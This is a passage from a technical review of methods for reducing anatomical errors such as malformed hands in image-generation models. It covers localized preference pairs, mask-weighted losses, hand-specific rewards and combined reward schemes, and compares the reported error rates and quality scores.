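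The third row is based on HG-DPO, which Na, Kim and Lee (2025) describe in *Boost Your Human Image Generation Model via Direct Preference Optimization*. HG-DPO uses real photographs as the preferred pictures and moves the generator toward them in stages. An earlier version of the paper, *Boost Your Own Human Image Generation Model via Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), lists the high cost of human labels as one obstacle to building preference pairs for pictures of people. Li, Shi and their co-authors reproduced only the first, easy stage with their own data, so 37.1% isn't a fair test of the full method. The easy stage may beat ordinary ranking because the best and worst pictures in a large group are more likely to differ in something as obvious as a broken limb.

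The results on SDXL look worse than they are when measured in percentage points. Localized pairs cut the odds of an error by 42% on FLUX.1-dev and 50% on SDXL. Ordinary pairs cut them by 1% on FLUX.1-dev and 32% on SDXL, so on SDXL they achieved much of the reduction that localized pairs did. SDXL may draw bodies so badly that even a reward model often scores the worse of two images lower.

The good pictures in the localized pairs also came from FLUX, so SDXL could improve by copying a stronger model. Fine-tuning on the good pictures alone lowered SDXL's error rate to 82.0%, which was about half the improvement from the full pairs. The same fine-tuning lowered FLUX.1-dev's error rate only to 39.1%, so most of that model's improvement came from the damaged copies.

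### Weighting the damaged region

Even in a localized pair, a small hand supplies very little of the training loss. The full ASAP method changes this by multiplying the squared error at each point by

1 + αM

where M is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it. With α = 10, the damaged region gets a weight of 11 and everything else a weight of 1. A region covering 1% of the picture then has 11 ÷ (11 + 99), or 10%, of the total weight. A region covering 5% has 37%.

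Adding this weight to plain DPO lowered FLUX.1-dev's error rate by only one percentage point. A difference that small could easily be chance, since Li, Shi and colleagues averaged their results over about 2,500 pictures per model (five sets for the 500 prompts). The mask was more useful when combined with a limit on how far training separates the two pictures.

### The cost in overall quality

Plain DPO on localized pairs corrected many malformed bodies but made the pictures worse overall. FLUX.1-dev's average HPSv3 score fell from 10.31 to 9.68. If HPSv3 scores work like Bradley–Terry scores, people would prefer the original model's picture up to 65% of the time. PickScore, HPSv2.1 and an aesthetic score also fell, while ImageReward rose slightly, from 1.04 to 1.06.

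One likely cause is that plain DPO sets no limit on δ, which measures how much more the tuned model has improved on the good picture than on the damaged one. The loss keeps falling as δ grows, and δ can grow even while the model gets worse at drawing the good picture, as long as it gets worse at the damaged one faster. The two pictures are almost identical outside the damaged region, so pushing the model away from the damaged one may also push it away from much of what they share.

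ASAP therefore replaces the DPO loss with one that has a target:

loss = (δ − τ)²

Training widens the gap when δ is below τ and narrows it when δ is above τ. Li, Shi and colleagues set τ to 0.01 for FLUX.1-dev. With their usual β of 100, an unweighted gap of 0.01 equals 1 point on the Bradley–Terry scale. At that point, plain DPO would still be widening the gap with a bit more than half its starting strength (0.27 versus 0.5).

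| Training on localized pairs (FLUX.1-dev) | Pictures with errors | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.7% | 10.31 |
| Plain DPO | 29.3% | 9.68 |
| Mask weight only | 28.3% | 9.72 |
| Target gap only | 33.7% | 10.36 |
| Mask weight and target gap | 28.9% | 10.36 |

The target gap restored overall quality but lost about a third of the anatomical improvement, all of which returned when the mask was added. This makes sense if the target limits how much the model can change. Without a limit on δ, the model eventually corrects the hand even if the hand has no extra weight. The extra weight matters much more when δ has to stop at 0.01, because the model could otherwise reach that target by changing the background instead of the hand.

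τ has to be chosen for each model. On FLUX.1-dev, values of 0.001 or less left too many errors, while values of 0.1 or more lowered the HPSv3 score and hardly improved anatomy. The team used 0.002 for SDXL.

Plain DPO raised SDXL's HPSv3 score from 6.37 to 6.53, and the full method raised it to 7.45 with an error rate of 76.4%. But fine-tuning on the good pictures alone reached 7.23, so plain DPO missed most of the quality improvement those pictures could provide.

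HPSv3 is an imperfect measure of what the training makes worse. It gives attractive faces higher scores, so some of the drop in score could reflect plainer faces rather than worse pictures, and a restored score doesn't prove that nothing else got worse. A few pictures from the tuned model had a plausible hand making the wrong gesture, for example when the prompt asked for someone counting to five, and a judge that looks only for anatomical errors would pass them.

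### How solid the improvement is

Gemini 3 Pro's judgments matched people's only 82% of the time, across verdicts on single pictures and choices between two, but human raters also saw an improvement. They found errors in 45.2% of the original FLUX.1-dev's pictures and 26.8% of those from the full method, a larger fall than Gemini found. For SDXL, the rate fell from 97.5% to 85.7%. The human raters compared only the full method with the original models, so the comparison between kinds of pairs depends on Gemini alone.

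The improvement was smaller on prompts that the team hadn't written. On 1,250 scene descriptions from a public dataset, FLUX.1-dev's error rate fell from 22.3% to 17.6%, a relative drop of 21%, compared with 31% on the team's own prompts. When the original model badly deformed a body part, the tuned model often separated fused fingers or made other repairs but still left visible faults.

SDXL dates from 2023 and FLUX.1-dev from 2024, and the best current models probably make far fewer errors. Localized pairs might help these newer models less, because fewer errors remain, or more, because the remaining errors are small and hard to correct with ordinary feedback. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on a 2026 model.

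### Separate objectives for faces and hands

Training can also give hands more weight without preference pairs. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *FairHuman*, noticed that SDXL usually draws faces and hands well in close-up but distorts them when they are small parts of a larger scene. They concluded that the model can draw hands but that small ones contribute too little to the training loss. This is hard to reconcile with the results of the hobbyists who trained older generators on close-up hands and still got faulty ones, though a model that usually draws hands well can still draw some badly.

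The team fine-tuned SDXL on about 50,000 photographs of people, using one loss for the whole picture, another for the face and a third for the hands. The face and hand losses are the usual noise-prediction error, computed only inside a mask.

Fixed weights for the three losses would be the simplest choice. FairHuman instead recalculates them at each step using a rule from communication networks called minimum potential delay. If a network sends a file at speed v, the delay is 1/v. Here the speed is how fast an update improves each loss, and the method looks for the update d that minimizes

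1/(g₁·d) + 1/(g₂·d) + 1/(g₃·d)

where g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the gradients of the three losses. To see the effect with only two losses, suppose one update improves the whole picture at a speed of 4 and the hands at a speed of 1. The total delay is 1/4 + 1, or 1.25. An update with speeds of 3 and 2 has a total delay of 0.83, so the method prefers it even though the speeds add up to 5 in both cases. In the solution, each loss gets a weight of 1/(g·d)², so a loss that improves half as fast gets four times the weight.

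The next table shows how confidently a detector recognized hands and faces in the pictures from each version.

| Fine-tuning of SDXL | Hands | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-picture loss only | 92.8 | 83.8 |
| Three losses, fixed weights | 93.7 | 84.8 |
| Three losses, recalculated weights | 94.0 | 85.3 |

Most of the improvement came from adding the face and hand losses, and recalculating the weights added a little more. Overall preference scores also rose slightly, so there was no visible trade-off. But detector confidence is a weak measure of anatomy, since a detector can assign high confidence to a hand with six fingers.

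Li, Shi and colleagues' rerun of FairHuman is more informative because they counted pictures with errors. When they trained FLUX.1-dev on their own data with FairHuman's three losses, the error rate was 34.6%, compared with 39.1% for ordinary fine-tuning, and the HPSv3 score stayed at 10.32. The full ASAP method did better, at 28.9%, but a developer with good photographs and a program that finds hands can get a useful part of that improvement without damaging any pictures.

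### A reward for hands alone

A reward model can also specialize in hands. In *InfinityHuman*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained one for a system that turns a picture and a voice recording into a video of the person speaking. They used several text-to-image models to generate about 40,000 pictures from prompts involving hands. Ten trained annotators then scored hand distortion from 1 to 5. Their instructions covered finger count, twisting, blur, missing joints and hands that don't fit the action, such as a grasping hand with open fingers. The team then fine-tuned MPS, one of the preference models that Mannering and colleagues tested for attractiveness bias, on 10,000 pairs.

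During training, the system picks a random frame from a generated video, scores the hands, and adjusts the video model to raise the score. This keeps an attractive face from making up for a bad hand, to the extent that the annotators managed to ignore the face.

Average confidence in the positions of the hand joints rose only slightly, from 0.85 without the hand reward to 0.87 with it. Video quality, measured by FVD, improved by about 10% (from 845 to 759, where lower is better), but the quality of single frames, measured by FID, got about 6% worse (from 86.3 to 91.7, where lower is also better). Concentrating on hands could have caused the higher FID, though the improvement in FVD suggests otherwise.

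Six expert raters found unnatural hands in 2 of InfinityHuman's 78 videos, compared with 41 of 78 from OmniHuman, an earlier system. This is a much bigger difference, but the systems also differ in design and training data, so the hand reward's contribution can't be determined from this comparison.

### Asking only about anatomy

Käs, Schönherr and Leibe (2026), in *We Still See Broken Limbs*, kept ordinary comparisons but told raters to judge only anatomy. Ten raters made 10,002 comparisons between pictures with the same content and had no preference in 33% of cases. Some of those pairs must have been equally good or bad, so this doesn't mean that raters missed a third of the faults.

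Käs and colleagues trained a scorer on these choices. They used it to select the best of ten SDXL pictures for each prompt, and also used it as a reward for tuning SDXL. Separately, they tuned SDXL directly on the comparisons with Diffusion-DPO. Combining preference training with selection from ten pictures reduced severe anatomical errors to 4.1%, a lower rate than that of the much larger FLUX.1-dev.

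Picking from ten pictures is a powerful way to avoid errors, but it takes roughly ten times the computing power for each finished picture. With a perfect scorer and independent errors, a generator that made severe errors 73% of the time would deliver a bad picture only about 4% of the time (0.73¹⁰). Real scorers aren't perfect and some prompts are hard every time, so SDXL's actual error rate must have been below 73%. Still, the 4.1% figure reflects the combined system more than the tuned generator's ability to draw bodies.

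The supplement to *We Still See Broken Limbs* gives two reasons for caution about automatic measures of anatomy. Pose detectors' confidence agreed with people's choices at most 59% of the time, which weakens the detector results for FairHuman and InfinityHuman. In a small pilot, GPT-5 often described severely deformed bodies as correct. The paper doesn't test Gemini 3 Pro, the judge used for ASAP, but the human ratings suggest that Gemini did considerably better.

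The learned scorer looked much more reliable. Its average score for each version of SDXL correlated at 0.94 with how often people preferred that version to the original. But there were only eight versions, and one of them used the scorer to select its pictures. A scorer can also rank whole systems well while making many mistakes on single pictures.

### Combining rewards in newer models

Developers rarely want to improve only anatomy, so a reward for anatomy has to work alongside rewards for beauty and for following the prompt. Simply adding the scores can cause trouble, because training may mostly raise whichever score is easiest to raise. When Hong and colleagues added an extra score, ArtifactReward, to HPS, pictures became more realistic but lost some of the aesthetic gain.

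*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, from October 2026, gives the most detailed recipe for combining rewards on recent models. It combines a preference reward, trained on about 5 million LMArena votes, with rubric rewards, which break a judgment into yes-or-no questions for a vision-language model. One set of questions, averaging 18 per prompt, checks that the picture contains everything in the prompt. Another checks that it contains nothing unwanted, but applies only when the prompt is strict about what to include. The researchers put the rewards on a common scale and add them with equal weights.

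The researchers also use detectors for known kinds of reward hacking. If a detector finds a fault, it cancels any positive preference score for that picture, but a picture gets no bonus for being free of the fault. With this veto, the tuned FLUX.2 [dev] beat the original in 63% of comparisons judged by Gemini. When the researchers used the detectors as an ordinary reward instead, it won 53%.

The next table shows how the win rate changed as they added rewards.

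| Rewards used to tune FLUX.2 [dev] | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|
| Checklist of what the prompt asks for | 37% |
| Human preference | 51% |
| Both | 59% |
| Both, plus the check for unwanted additions | 64% |

Adding the second checklist raised the win rate by five points. Increasing the number of votes behind the preference reward from about 500,000 to 5.6 million raised the win rate by three points, from 61% to 64%. Asking about something new can therefore help more than collecting ten times as many of the same votes.

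The final version, an average of two differently trained models, gained 69 Elo points on LMArena, equivalent to winning about 60% of comparisons with the original. Ideogram 4 gained about 20 points, but this gain is less certain because its new score has a margin of error of 13 points.

None of this targets hands directly. The checklist of requested content covers only what the prompt mentions or implies, and few people specify five fingers on each hand when they ask for a violinist. The researchers built detectors for the two kinds of reward hacking they kept seeing, which were garbled text and photorealism in pictures meant to have another style. But a veto would suit anatomy well. If a picture of a violinist earned 1.2 points for preference and 0.5 for matching the prompt, a detector that found a sixth finger would cut the total from 1.7 to 0.5, however attractive the face was. Hidden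 hands and false alarms would still be a problem, as they are for other automatic detectors.

The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a "portrait reward" that the Qwen team used in training its own image model, along with rewards for aesthetics and for matching the prompt. The team trained the portrait reward on a separate set of human preferences. It covers plausible anatomy, facial proportions, details that preserve a person's identity, and the texture of skin and hair. The team puts all the rewards on similar scales and adjusts their weights during training so that none dominates.

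The report gives only example pictures and general descriptions for this stage of training, and the improvements it mentions are in texture and realism. The portrait reward mostly covers the face, skin and hair, with hands included under anatomy. Although it separates people from other subjects, it still scores hands and faces together, so a picture with a beautiful face and a slightly wrong hand could still score well.

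The Qwen team also sorts failures by their apparent cause, using evaluations, user feedback and a search for bad examples. If the model seems to lack knowledge of something, they collect more training pictures of it. If the cause seems to be too little reinforcement learning, they adjust the rewards. If the model misread the prompt, they improve the program that rewrites prompts. This lets developers work on a fault without waiting for it to change many votes, as long as someone reports it or the evaluations catch it.

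Two other papers propose more specialized rewards. *PortraitGen* (2026) pairs a general reward model with one for realistic people, and argues that earlier work on portraits focused on preserving identity and often neglected limbs and extra fingers. It trains and evaluates the generator with the same two reward models, so high scores on them alone would be weak evidence of better hands. *Diagnose-to-Generate* (2026) uses a model called ARGUS to draw boxes around suspected faults, so that training can assign the reward by region. The boxes would give newly generated pictures something like ASAP's masks, without anyone having to damage a good picture first. How much this helps with hands depends on how often the boxes are right.
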